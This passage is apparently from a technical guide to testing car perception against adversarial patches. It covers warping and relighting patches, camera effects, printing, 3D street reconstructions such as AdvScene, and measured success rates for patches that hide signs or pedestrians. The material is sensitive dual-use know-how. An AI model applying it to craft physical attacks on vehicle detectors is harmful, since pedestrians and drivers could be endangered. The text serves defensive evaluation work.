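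An affine transformation reproduces the perspective of an angled sign less accurately the closer the sign is to the camera. Suppose a square sign 0.9 metres across is 9 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels and is turned 60° away. It appears about 60 pixels wide instead of 120, with a near edge 125 pixels tall and a far edge 115 pixels tall. An affine transformation narrows the patch correctly but makes both edges about 120 pixels tall. Shifting and scaling alone would leave the patch square. At 3 metres, the edges should be 414 and 319 pixels tall, and the affine version would look plainly wrong.

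### Matching the light with two numbers

Relighting changes the patch's brightness and contrast to match the light on its carrier. For a patch $P$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, REAP uses

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta .$$

The software pools the red, green and blue values of all pixels on the sign. It sets $\beta$ to their 20th percentile and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and the 20th.

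For example, a stop sign in shade might have a 20th percentile brightness of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55, which gives $\beta = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.40$. Black areas of the patch rise from 0 to 0.15, white areas fall from 1 to 0.55, and a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.35. The patch keeps 40% of its original contrast. Without relighting, its white areas would be nearly twice as bright as the sign's 80th percentile.

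The software relights the patch first, then warps both the patch and a mask $M$ that marks its shape. With $t$ for the warp and $X$ for the photograph, the patched image is

$$X' = t(M) \odot t(P') + \big(1 - t(M)\big) \odot X ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Along the edges of the patch, the warped mask has values between 0 and 1, which blends patch and sign and avoids a jagged seam.

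The percentile rule can fail on signs that are nearly all one colour. If black lettering covers only 15% of a white sign, the 20th percentile is a white pixel. Both percentiles are then almost equal, so $\alpha$ is close to zero and the patch fades to a pale, nearly uniform square. A tester who adapts the rule to other objects, such as a plain jacket, should check for very small values of $\alpha$ before trusting a low attack success rate.

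### The realism test

To test how closely a rendered patch matches a printed one, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in each of four scenes, with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the same patch onto each patch-free photograph and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch, using 44 matched pairs in all.

The corners of the patch were off by an average of 1.13 (presumably in pixels) with the full perspective warp, 1.35 with an affine transformation, and 1.72 with shifting and scaling alone. The lighting adjustment had a typical error in pixel values of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly lower than the 0.113 from fitting a polynomial to the sign's colours and the 0.117 from matching the mean and spread of its brightness.

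An error of 0.110 would be more than a quarter of the contrast in the shaded example, where the whole patch spans a range of 0.40. The error on new signs may be somewhat higher, because the researchers chose the 20th percentile after finding that it gave the lowest error on these same 44 pairs. The comparison also covers only pixels, so it does not establish that a detector responds to the rendered patch as it does to the printed one.

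Detectors are sensitive to how the patch is relit. The table shows mean average precision on patched REAP-S signs, where a lower value means a more effective patch.

| Rendering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective warp, 20th percentile | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine warp, 20th percentile | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Shift and scale, 20th percentile | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| Perspective warp, 5th percentile | 47.4 | 41.7 |
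| Perspective warp, no relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Removing the relighting lowered the detectors' scores by 14 and 17 points, while using the crudest geometry lowered them by 3 and 1. Even moving from the 20th percentile to the 5th, which leaves the patch with more contrast, changed the score by about 6 points. Testers with limited time should therefore work on the lighting before refining the warp, at least for signs, which mostly face the road.

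### How well the patches worked on real signs

Hingun and colleagues compared REAP-S with the kind of synthetic test common in earlier work. The synthetic test used one drawn sign per class, pasted at a random place in a photograph and rotated by up to 15°. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of signs recognised without a patch that the detector failed to recognise with one. The medium patch is 10 by 20 inches, and the large one is two medium patches.

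| Detector | Signs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Synthetic | 73.1% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Real | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | Synthetic | 88.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| YOLOF | Real | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| DINO | Synthetic | 56.9% | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| DINO | Real | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% |

The synthetic test overstated every success rate, most of all for small and medium patches. It also underestimated training on patched images as a defence. Against a Faster R-CNN trained this way, the small patch succeeded on 43.9% of synthetic signs but only 5.1% of real ones.

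The ranking of sign classes also changed. On Faster R-CNN, large rectangles looked far more vulnerable than medium ones in the synthetic test (84.8% and 50.8%) but less vulnerable on real signs (10.2% and 34.0%). Hingun and colleagues see no clear relationship between the two sets of rates. That seems too strong, since the rank correlation over the 11 classes is about 0.87 and the same two classes were the hardest to attack in both tests. The larger problem is saturation, since seven classes reached 100% in the synthetic test on YOLOF but ranged from 25% to 89% on real signs.

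The 39.2% is a plain mean over classes, although more than half of the signs are circular. Weighting each class by its number of signs gives about 32%, and about 84% for the synthetic test. A success can also mean that the detector assigned the wrong class, and REAP-S has separate classes for small and large diamonds. The patch succeeded on 89% of small diamonds and 6% of large ones, so the detector may often have mistaken small diamonds for large ones, which would hardly matter to a car. In the version with 100 types of sign, the small patch raised the failure rate of Faster R-CNN from 4.3% to 15.4%, a rise of 11 percentage points, compared with 30 points in REAP-S.

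### Whether the findings still hold

These results cover detectors from 2015 to 2022 and patches made from at most 50 photographs per class. Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches on signs are a smaller threat than earlier work had suggested. They also concluded, tentatively, that training on patched images might be a sufficient defence.

Later studies have mostly changed the setting instead of repeating the benchmark. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, but for pedestrians. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, from 2026, is closer to REAP. Researchers covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars and photographed it at four distances. Four classifiers each judged all four photographs and named the sign correctly in only 6 of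 the 16 cases. This is a small sample, and the bars covered about twice the share of the sign that REAP's small patch covers on a stop sign.

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the idea that realistic rendering makes patches harmless. They made a clothing texture using the older detector YOLOv5 and tested it on other detectors in their reconstructed streets. It succeeded 81% of the time against the 2026 detector YOLO26, and 19% to 40% of the time against four detectors that search for objects matching a text description. The texture covers the torso, sleeves and trousers, a much larger area than a 10-inch patch on a sign, so REAP's low rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to patterned clothing.

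*AdvScene* points out that REAP shows each sign in a fixed photograph, so a tester can't follow one patch as the car approaches it. A 3D reconstruction of the street can supply the missing views.

### What a flat, evenly lit patch leaves out

A homography is only right for a flat surface, so it can't reproduce how a patch looks on a jacket, which is curved even before it folds. If a patch 40 centimetres wide lies on a chest shaped like a cylinder with a radius of 20 centimetres, it appears only 34 centimetres wide from the front, and stripes at its edges look about half as wide as those in the middle. If the wearer turns by 45°, about a tenth of the patch disappears round the side of the body.

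Detectors respond to the movement of limbs and cloth. When Wang and colleagues made their texture using a single fixed pose, its success rate in moving scenes was 60%, compared with 85% when they included body motion. For images of pedestrians, it is therefore safer to attach the patch to a 3D body model than to warp it flat onto a photograph. Patches on a poster or the rear door of a van don't need a 3D model because these surfaces stay flat.

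REAP also relights the whole patch with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a lamp post's shadow falls across half of a sign, the two halves need different values of $\alpha$. A tester can draw a shadow mask and darken only the part of the patch inside it, but someone has to find the shadow first. Coloured light is harder to reproduce. REAP uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for red, green and blue, so an orange street lamp does not tint the patch. Fitting each colour separately would give the patch the colour of the sign, because the software can't distinguish a red sign in white light from a white sign in red light. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the light's tint from bright, nearly colourless areas elsewhere in the scene.

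Gloss is subject to another limit, because cameras store pixel values that are not proportional to light. In the common sRGB format, halving the light turns a value of 1.0 into about 0.74 and a value of 0.5 into about 0.36. Both fall by roughly the same factor, so a single $\alpha$ imitates dimmer light quite well. A reflection, however, adds light. If it adds a tenth of the maximum, black rises from 0 to 0.35 but mid-grey rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, so no single $\beta$ fits both. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by converting pixel values to linear values, which are proportional to light, before they relight and then converting them back.

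### Printing as a rendering step

Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, so testers need to convert the digital patch to the printer's colours before relighting it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured these colours for decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each scanned colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average colourfulness fell from 60.1 to 32.7. A tester can use such a chart as a lookup table, replacing each colour in the patch with the one the printer produces.

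Restricting a patch to a printer's duller colours does not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues made patches with identical settings apart from the available colours. Against one segmentation network, patches limited to the printer's colours succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for those with an idealised palette. Against another network, the rates were 43% and 55%. These results show that printable colours don't lower a patch's success rate by a fixed amount. They don't predict what happens when someone prints a patch designed for a screen, because each of these patches was designed for its palette from the start.

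A printed patch differs from its digital file in more than colour. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), the printed patch was less saturated than the original, but a simple digital imitation of the print performed much like the original patch, while the real prints performed differently.

### The order in which the camera changes the patch

After light leaves the patch, the camera alters it in a fixed order. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the processing chain of a vehicle camera, and Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, give formulas for the optical and sensor stages. Combined with the steps before the camera, the order is roughly this:

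| Step | Effect on the patch | How to imitate it on a finished photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Colours shift and become duller | Replace colours using a printed chart |
| Light on the surface | Shading, tint, shadow, gloss | Relight in linear values |
| View from the camera | Tilt, folds, objects in front | Warp the patch and mask the hidden parts |
| Lens and movement | Distortion and blur | Distort and blur the patch to match its surroundings |
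| Exposure and sensor | Bright areas lose detail, noise appears | Cap bright values and copy the noise level nearby |
| Colour reconstruction and tone curve | False colours at fine edges, altered contrast | Convert back from linear values |
| Scaling and compression | Fine detail merges or disappears | Repeat on the whole image, if at all |

The order in which the software applies blur, brightness limits and noise affects the result. Suppose a white area of the patch reflects four times as much light as the sensor can record, and motion blur mixes it equally with a black area. The blurred light is still twice the maximum, so the camera records pure white. If the software caps the white at the maximum before blurring, it produces mid-grey instead. Blurring after adding noise is also wrong, because it smooths the noise away.

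A photograph already contains noise and blur from the camera. *JOCA* (2025) adds noise and motion blur to whole driving photographs from the Waymo dataset without accounting for what is already there, which limits how faithful the result can be. In a patch test, it is better to apply these effects only to the patch and match their strength in the surrounding image. Fully rendered scenes don't have this problem. *VALERIE22* (2023), a synthetic dataset of city streets, starts from linear light and applies noise, exposure and a tone curve to the whole image, with settings that approximate the camera of a real dataset.

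Some camera effects are too small to be worth simulating. By the formula in *DiffPhysCam*, a wide-angle car camera (3.6 mm lens, aperture f/1.8, 3-micrometre pixels) focused at 20 metres would blur a patch at 9 metres by less than a fifth of a pixel. Motion blur is much larger. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels and an exposure of 30 milliseconds, a pedestrian crossing 9 metres away at 1.5 metres a second moves 6 pixels during the exposure. If the taxi is turning at 30° a second, the blur is about 19 pixels long, while a half-metre patch at that distance is only 67 pixels wide.

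Simulated motion blur is also fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues photographed a spinning disc at three speeds and six exposure times, and the simulated blur was within 8% of the real blur in all 18 cases. Their noise model was less accurate. Measurements at different camera settings didn't fit one formula, so the researchers adjusted the noise by eye. Copying the noise from the part of the photograph around the patch avoids this problem.

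Tests should include blur, even though detectors cope with it well, because it may remove the fine detail of a patch while leaving a pedestrian's outline recognisable. In *SS-SFR* (2024), blur that halved the sharpness of simulated driving images changed the performance of three detectors by less than 2%. Testers also cannot assume that blur always stops a patch from working. In *ARMOR* (2026), an undefended detector's confidence in moving toy cars, seen from above, was only 0.11 when they carried printed patches.

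Car cameras also record colour differently from phones. Kühr and colleagues note that some automotive sensors replace most of their colour filters with clear ones. A sensor with one red pixel for every three clear ones can't distinguish blue from green, so areas of a patch that differ only in being blue or green would look the same in its images. Photographs from an ordinary camera would overstate the contrast between those areas.

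Compression should be applied after the patch is inserted, because a camera compresses the finished image. Researchers have sometimes compressed the patch beforehand instead. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) saved the patch itself as a JPEG file and reloaded it, which lowered its success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points. The patch is much smaller in a finished image. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and a patch 29 pixels wide spans fewer than four of them, so the drop in success rate on the road could be quite different.

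### On the object or elsewhere in the scene

A patch can also affect the detection of objects it doesn't touch. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) argues that this matters more for cars than for surveillance cameras. Someone who wants to evade a surveillance camera wears the patch, but few attackers want to be invisible to an approaching car. A more plausible danger is that someone puts a patch on a wall to hide other people from the car.

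They tested patches from three earlier methods on the detector YOLOv2. They placed each 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image, and used only images in which it covered no labelled object. They then moved the patch to the bottom right, and separately tested it in the original corner on YOLOv2 with different trained weights. The table shows how many points the patch reduced average precision for people, ignoring false detections on the patch itself.

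| Method | Original corner | Opposite corner | Original corner, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Lee et al. | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Saha et al. | 16.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

Only the method of Saha et al. had a substantial effect on people elsewhere in the image. Moving the patch removed three quarters of that effect, and changing the weights removed nearly all of it.

The scoring matters even more for the method of Lee et al. The detector reported people on the patch but still found the real ones. Average precision therefore falls from 76% to 11% if false detections on the patch count, but only to 74% if they don't.

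These patches were made for one fixed corner, so their weakness elsewhere is unsurprising. Patches made with varied positions might keep more of their effect, and newer detectors may use distant parts of the image differently from YOLOv2. But a patch that works in only one part of the image would affect just a few frames, because a roadside poster moves across the camera's view as the car approaches. A poster 3 metres to the side of the camera's line of sight appears 171 pixels from the centre of the image at a distance of 21 metres and 400 pixels at 9 metres.

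A patch on a jacket or a sign moves with its carrier, so the two always appear together in the detector's input. This may partly explain why, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, patches on the vehicle generally did better when printed than in the digital test. *Fool the Stoplight*, an intermediate case, places patches under traffic lights. It varies the patch's brightness and shifts its position slightly, so that the patch doesn't depend on exact placement.

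For the taxi's kerbside poster, the tester has to take the key points and relighting values from the poster, not from the pedestrian in front of it. The poster may hang in the shade of a bus shelter while the pedestrian stands in the sun. The tester should place the poster only where the photograph shows a surface that could hold one. Missed pedestrians should be counted separately from false detections on the poster.

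## Rebuilding a real place in 3D and attaching the patch to it

To show a patch as the taxi approaches it, a tester can rebuild the street in 3D from photographs, attach the patch to a surface once, and then move the camera. The tester could instead paste the patch into every frame of a video, but *ALLUDE* (2026) reports that an error of a couple of pixels in the patch's corners can make the patch look drastically different from frame to frame. At 21 metres, where a half-metre patch is 29 pixels wide, two pixels are 7% of its width.

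### How Gaussian splatting turns photographs into a scene

Most recent reconstructions use the form of 3D Gaussian splatting introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). The method starts from photographs of a place where nothing moves. Software finds points that appear in several photographs and calculates the positions of those points and of the cameras. Every point then becomes a Gaussian, a soft-edged blob with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The blobs can be long and thin or almost flat, so a few can represent a stretch of kerb.

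To draw an image, the software projects the blobs into the camera's view, sorts them from near to far and blends them. The colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j),$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel, which fades towards the blob's edge. Suppose a pixel shows a red blob with an opacity of 0.6, a white one behind it with 0.5, and an opaque grey wall. Red contributes 60% of the colour, white 20% (half of the 40% that the red lets through) and grey the remaining 20%.

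At first the blobs look nothing like the street. The software draws the scene from the position of one of the original cameras, compares the drawing with the photograph taken there, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this thousands of times and adds blobs where detail is missing. Afterwards it can draw the scene from places where no camera stood.

Each blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, so a car bonnet can gleam from one side only. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses this to hide adversarial textures that appear only from certain viewpoints. The same effect can accidentally give a tester's patch the right pattern from one side and a wrong one from another, so checking it from a single viewpoint isn't enough.

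### AdvScene: from one patched picture to a patch in the scene

Yuan and Zhang published AdvScene in May 2026 to measure how a patch performs across a whole scene. They first photograph the place from many positions without a patch and rebuild it with Gaussian splatting. They then choose one viewpoint, the anchor view, and use existing attack software to make a patch for it. This gives them a patched image and a mask of the patch's outline. Next, they attach the patch to the object in 3D. Finally, they render the scene from many viewpoints, keeping the patch unchanged as a printed one would be, and run the vision model on each image.

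Attaching the patch is the difficult stage because only one image shows it, and many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that image. For example, a coloured film halfway between the camera and a stop sign would look right from the anchor view but appear to hang in mid-air from any other.

AdvScene therefore starts from the blobs that already form the sign's surface and lets only their colour and opacity change. These are often too few or too large to hold a fine pattern, since they were only needed to show plain red paint. AdvScene adds small new blobs on a plane fitted to the front of the sign, and limits how far they can slide along it or move away from it. The software then adjusts all of these blobs to minimise a weighted sum of five error terms, or losses:

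| The loss penalises | It prevents |
|---|---|
| Differences from the patched image, inside the mask | A faded or blurred pattern |
| Changes to the anchor view outside the mask | Altered surroundings, such as a colour shift on the rest of the sign |
| Colour changes in other views, outside the area where the patch should appear | A patch that looks right from one side but smears across the scene from another |
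| Opaque material in other views, outside the same area | Haze and stray fragments |
| Distance between the new blobs and the surface | A patch that floats in front of the sign or sinks behind it |

None of the five compares the pattern itself with a patched image from a second viewpoint, because no such image exists. AdvScene relies on the blobs lying flat on the sign to make the pattern foreshorten as a printed one would.

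Yuan and Zhang tested the method's parts by removing them one at a time. Without the new blobs, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the surface constraint, the patch matched the anchor view slightly better (0.115), but the depth error in other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135. Removing the losses for other views raised that depth error only to 0.127, so these losses seem to matter less than the method's description suggests. These figures measure errors in images and depth, and even a small error might change a vision model's output.

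### The operational envelope

The output of AdvScene is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is one combination of camera position, direction and lens settings, $\Theta$ is the set of all combinations considered, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, testers sample combinations and report the success rate for each range of distance or angle.

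Because of its name, the envelope is easily confused with the operational design domain (ODD), which a developer chooses to describe where a vehicle is supposed to work. The envelope has to be measured for each combination of patch, object and model. The patch is dangerous where the envelope and the ODD overlap. Suppose a jacket patch hides its wearer between 4 and 12 metres from a taxi, and the taxi needs 9 metres to stop at 30 km/h. If the pedestrian has been walking along an open pavement, the taxi has already detected them from farther away. If they step out from behind a parked van 11 metres ahead, they are inside the envelope from the start, and the taxi detects them too late.

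### Seven scenes with printed patches

To check AdvScene against reality, Yuan and Zhang used seven objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a book, a laptop and an envelope. For each object, they made a patch meant to produce a chosen wrong label, printed it, attached it and photographed it from different positions, taking about 305 images per scene. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the AdvScene version from the same place, giving them matched pairs. They also made an image-plane overlay by warping the digital patch for each view and pasting it onto a rendering of the clean scene.

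Over all images, the printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of cases. AdvScene gave 45.96% and the overlay 51.72%. Yuan and Zhang express this as 99.30% consistency for AdvScene and 93.54% for the overlay, which is simply 100 minus the difference in percentage points. Splitting the images by distance and viewing angle gives a less flattering result for both:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Overlay |
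|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

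The overlay was least accurate at close range with viewing angles beyond 45°, where the printed patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the overlay keeping its front-facing appearance at any angle. AdvScene's result under these conditions almost exactly matched that of the printed patch.

Printed patches can still succeed at steep angles. Between 1 and 3 metres, views beyond 45° had the highest success rate in the table, at 66.89%. Yuan and Zhang don't explain the contrast. The rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, each with its own patch. If so, part of the difference between rows comes from the objects rather than the angle.

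Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overstated the success rate by 17 percentage points in nearly head-on views and by 15 at moderate angles. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction and the camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. The overlay understated the rate for the same views by 11 and 12 points, so it was closer to the printed patch's rate at the longest distances.

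Such errors are much smaller in the overall figures because overestimates and underestimates cancel. With each row weighted equally, AdvScene was off by 6.3 points on average and the overlay by 19.0, compared with overall differences of 0.7 and 6.5.

Even equal success rates within a row would not guarantee that the printed and rendered patches succeed on the same images. Suppose that, in 100 matched pairs, the printed patch succeeds only in the first 45 and the rendered patch only in the next 46. The rates differ by one percentage point, but the outcomes agree only in the nine pairs where both patches fail. Yuan and Zhang compared rates and did not report how often the two images in a pair gave the same result.

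### From a classifier at arm's length to a car

The physical check used a single image classifier, a Vision Transformer, and each patch was made to fool that same model. Unlike a classifier, which only labels the picture, a detector must also find the sign in the scene, and a patch can affect that step differently. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether AdvScene reproduces a detector's failures.

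Distance is an equally serious limit. With a camera whose focal length is 1,200 pixels, a stop sign 0.9 metres wide is 360 pixels wide in the image at 3 metres, but only 51 pixels wide at 21 metres, where the taxi has to start braking from 50 km/h. Yuan and Zhang treat the check as a calibration and rely on AdvScene mainly at near and medium distances, where it agreed best with the photographs. A car's camera is rarely within 3 metres of a roadside sign, so driving mostly happens at distances where the method was least accurate or had not been checked.

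The rendered patch also keeps the lighting of the anchor image, so AdvScene can show a sign from new camera positions but not with the sun in a different place. Yuan and Zhang list shadows, weather, motion blur, glossy surfaces and printing errors among the factors they left out.

### 59 objects and 28 streets

With that calibration, Yuan and Zhang rendered 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 Waymo scenes with traffic signs. They made one patch per scene, which covered 20% of the object by default. They varied nine conditions, including the camera's tilt, distance and position around the object. For each condition they used 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each value. This gave 2,457 views per scene, which they rendered with and without the patch.

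They varied the conditions one at a time from the anchor view, so a sweep over distance, for example, keeps the original angle. The results therefore cover nine lines through the operational envelope and can miss combinations, such as a view that is both farther and more oblique. The physical check had shown how much such combinations can matter.

On the CO3D objects, patches meant to produce a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view and quickly lost their effect as the camera moved. Rolling the camera about its own axis mattered least, since the patch keeps its size and shape. Patches that only had to suppress the right label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed when the camera moved too far away or to the side.

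The measured envelope also depended on how the patch was made. Patches optimised only for the anchor view, without expectation over transformation, had almost no effect from other viewpoints. A tester who uses such a patch will find a narrow envelope and may wrongly attribute it to the detector's robustness.

When Yuan and Zhang put a patch made for a book in one scene on books in other scenes, its success rate fell almost to the level without a patch. They tested this only on classifiers, with patches meant to produce a specific wrong label. If the finding holds more widely, the results apply to an attacker who has photographed the target in advance, and much less to a printed pattern that anyone could download and stick on a sign.

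On the Waymo streets, where the patch was meant to hide a sign from a detector, the envelopes were lopsided. The signs stand at the side of the road and the anchor view already shows them at an angle, so equal movements in opposite directions have different effects, and a tester who measures only one side could badly misjudge the other. Suppose a sign is 6 metres ahead of the camera and 3 metres to the right. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, it appears 600 pixels from the centre of the picture. Moving the camera 3 metres to the right would centre the sign, but moving it 3 metres to the left would put the sign 1,200 pixels from the centre, outside a picture 1,920 pixels wide.

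The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also responded differently to the same changes of view. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture near the sign and RT-DETR more on the surrounding scene, but they didn't test this. Two detectors that fail equally often at the anchor view can still fail at different points of the car's approach, and the car's software may have time to recover from only one of these failures.

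### Pedestrians and vehicles in reconstructed streets

AdvScene assumes a mostly static scene and a rigid surface, so it can't put a patch on a walking pedestrian. Wang and colleagues do this by inserting animated pedestrians into reconstructed streets. They optimised their clothing texture in Waymo scenes and then tested it in scenes from two other datasets:

| Patch, tested against YOLOv5 | Waymo | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
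|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 41% | 15% | 25% |
| Texture of Wang and colleagues | 85% | 97% | 60% |

The older patch did much worse in nuScenes scenes than in Waymo scenes, whereas the new texture did better in nuScenes. Neither dataset is therefore harder for all patches, and a tester can't use a fixed factor to convert a success rate from one dataset to another. When the researchers optimised the new texture without reconstructed scenes, its success rate on Waymo fell from 85% to 62%.

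Wang and colleagues also filmed a person walking in the printed clothing. The detector found the person in 7.5% of the frames by day and 25.4% at night, so the texture also worked in the real world. But they did not rebuild the places where they filmed, so they could not compare each frame with a rendering from the same position. The videos are therefore better evidence that the clothing works than that the reconstructed streets are accurate.

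In *DecoupleGS*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) combine reconstructed backgrounds with separately reconstructed cars that can move and react. They tested UniAD, a driving model that plans a path from camera images, on real images and on renderings of the same scenes. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 metres on their renderings, and 0.94 to 1.15 metres on renderings from three other simulators. The shortest time to collision was 3.5 seconds on real images and 3.3 seconds on their renderings.

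To keep the simulation fast, Li and colleagues delete less important blobs from each vehicle and replace the colours of the rest with the nearest of 1,024 stored entries. This hardly changes how a plain van looks, but it could damage an adversarial pattern, so a tester who put a patch on one of these vehicles would have to exempt the patch from both steps. The method is also designed for rigid road users, so it doesn't suit a pedestrian in a loose jacket.

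### Driving a rebuilt street

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, compared a reconstruction with real driving in a closed loop. They recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich, rebuilt its layout and parked cars in CARLA, and used Gaussian splatting to render the camera images. A neural network steered from those images while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They ran the network three times in each setting:

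| | Real car | Splatted images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route driven | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |

The steering network evidently performed far better on the splatted images than on CARLA's. A tester using only CARLA's images would have concluded that it couldn't drive down the street at all. But there were only three runs, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that simulators can produce different outcomes in repeated runs, which makes the gap harder to measure.

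The simulated car also took a noticeably different path. At 67.3% of the measured points, it was outside the corridor that Jannussi and colleagues used for comparison, by about half a metre on average. A difference of that size can cause a collision on a street narrowed by parked cars, and it changes the angle and distance at which the camera sees a patch. The typical pixel error, calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratio, was about 0.15 for the splatted images and 0.27 for ordinary CARLA images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

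Other studies have compared driving software's outputs on real and rendered input. *SaLF* (2025), which represents scenes differently from Gaussian splatting, compared detections, predicted movements and planned paths in 187 highway sequences. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) replayed 50 recordings of cars following or cutting in, and measured how far the simulated drive drifted from the real one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tried to separate the effects of rendering errors from those of difficult situations. The accuracy of a model's map of its surroundings changed little between two sets of rendered views, while the model's planning score fell more, which suggests that the unfamiliar situations caused most of the decline.

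None of these comparisons included an adversarial patch. A detector that finds the same ordinary cars in real and rendered images may still respond differently to a patched car in each, because blurring fine detail may disrupt the patch's pattern while leaving the car recognisable. The missing experiment would combine the two approaches by rebuilding a street, attaching a printed patch to a sign or van there, and running a detector on photographs and renderings from the same positions at 10, 20 and 30 metres.

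### Views and light that nobody recorded

A recording car usually drives down a street once, so its cameras see each object from a narrow range of directions. *CARLA-GS* (2026) warns that views outside that range can show tearing, especially on nearby vehicles that appear in few images. *SymDrive* (2025) rendered streets from 3 metres to the side of the recorded path, about a lane away. An ordinary splatting method scored an FID of 131 there (lower is better), and SymDrive's own method, which restores the damaged images, scored 75.

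A restoration network may alter the adversarial pattern, as diffusion models that repaint road users can. Testers should therefore attach the patch after restoration or stay close to the recorded path.

Testers can check renderings from a new viewpoint against real images held back from the reconstruction. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) rebuilt streets from the front camera alone, rendered them from the position of the front-left camera, and compared a detector's output on the renderings with its output on the real front-left images. For the taxi, a tester could leave every tenth photograph of the crossing out of the reconstruction and make the same comparison at those viewpoints, first with a clean jacket or sign and then with a printed patch on it.

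Changing the light is harder because ordinary splatting stores the colour of a surface and the light on it together, so a street recorded in the afternoon keeps its afternoon light. *R-PGA* (2026) separates the two for a vehicle by estimating its base colour, its roughness and how metallic it is. When the researchers tried this on a whole outdoor scene, the reconstruction collapsed because too few photographs covered its outer parts. They now rebuild only the vehicle this way and use an image-translation network to adapt the background.

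The physical check used a 1:24 model car photographed from 20 to 50 centimetres, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car. With the printed camouflage, a detector's average precision was 0.18 in normal light, 0.30 in strong light and 0.36 in low light, compared with about 0.91 in all three without it. The camouflage was less effective in strong and low light, even at the same range of distances. If the ODD includes daylight, twilight and lamp-lit nights, the most dependable option is still to record the crossing in all three.

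## Controls, measures and uncertainty

When a detector misses a pedestrian with an adversarial patch on their jacket, the patch's adversarial pattern may not be the cause. The detector might have missed the same pedestrian in a plain jacket, or with any other square on the chest. Testers can separate these causes by making several versions of each image. They also have to choose how to measure a patch's effect, and two measures can rank the same patches in opposite order.

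### Four versions of every image

The four versions show the empty street, the street with the pedestrian (the clean version), the pedestrian with a neutral patch, and the pedestrian with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same place. All four share the camera position, the light and the random seed, so even the simulated sensor noise is identical.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
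| Empty street on its own | False detections that have nothing to do with the pedestrian or the patch |
| Clean version and empty street | Whether the detector finds the pedestrian at all; misses here come from distance, darkness or poor compositing |
| Neutral and clean versions | The effect of covering part of the body |
| Adversarial and neutral versions | The effect of the pattern |
| Adversarial and clean versions | The whole effect of the patch |

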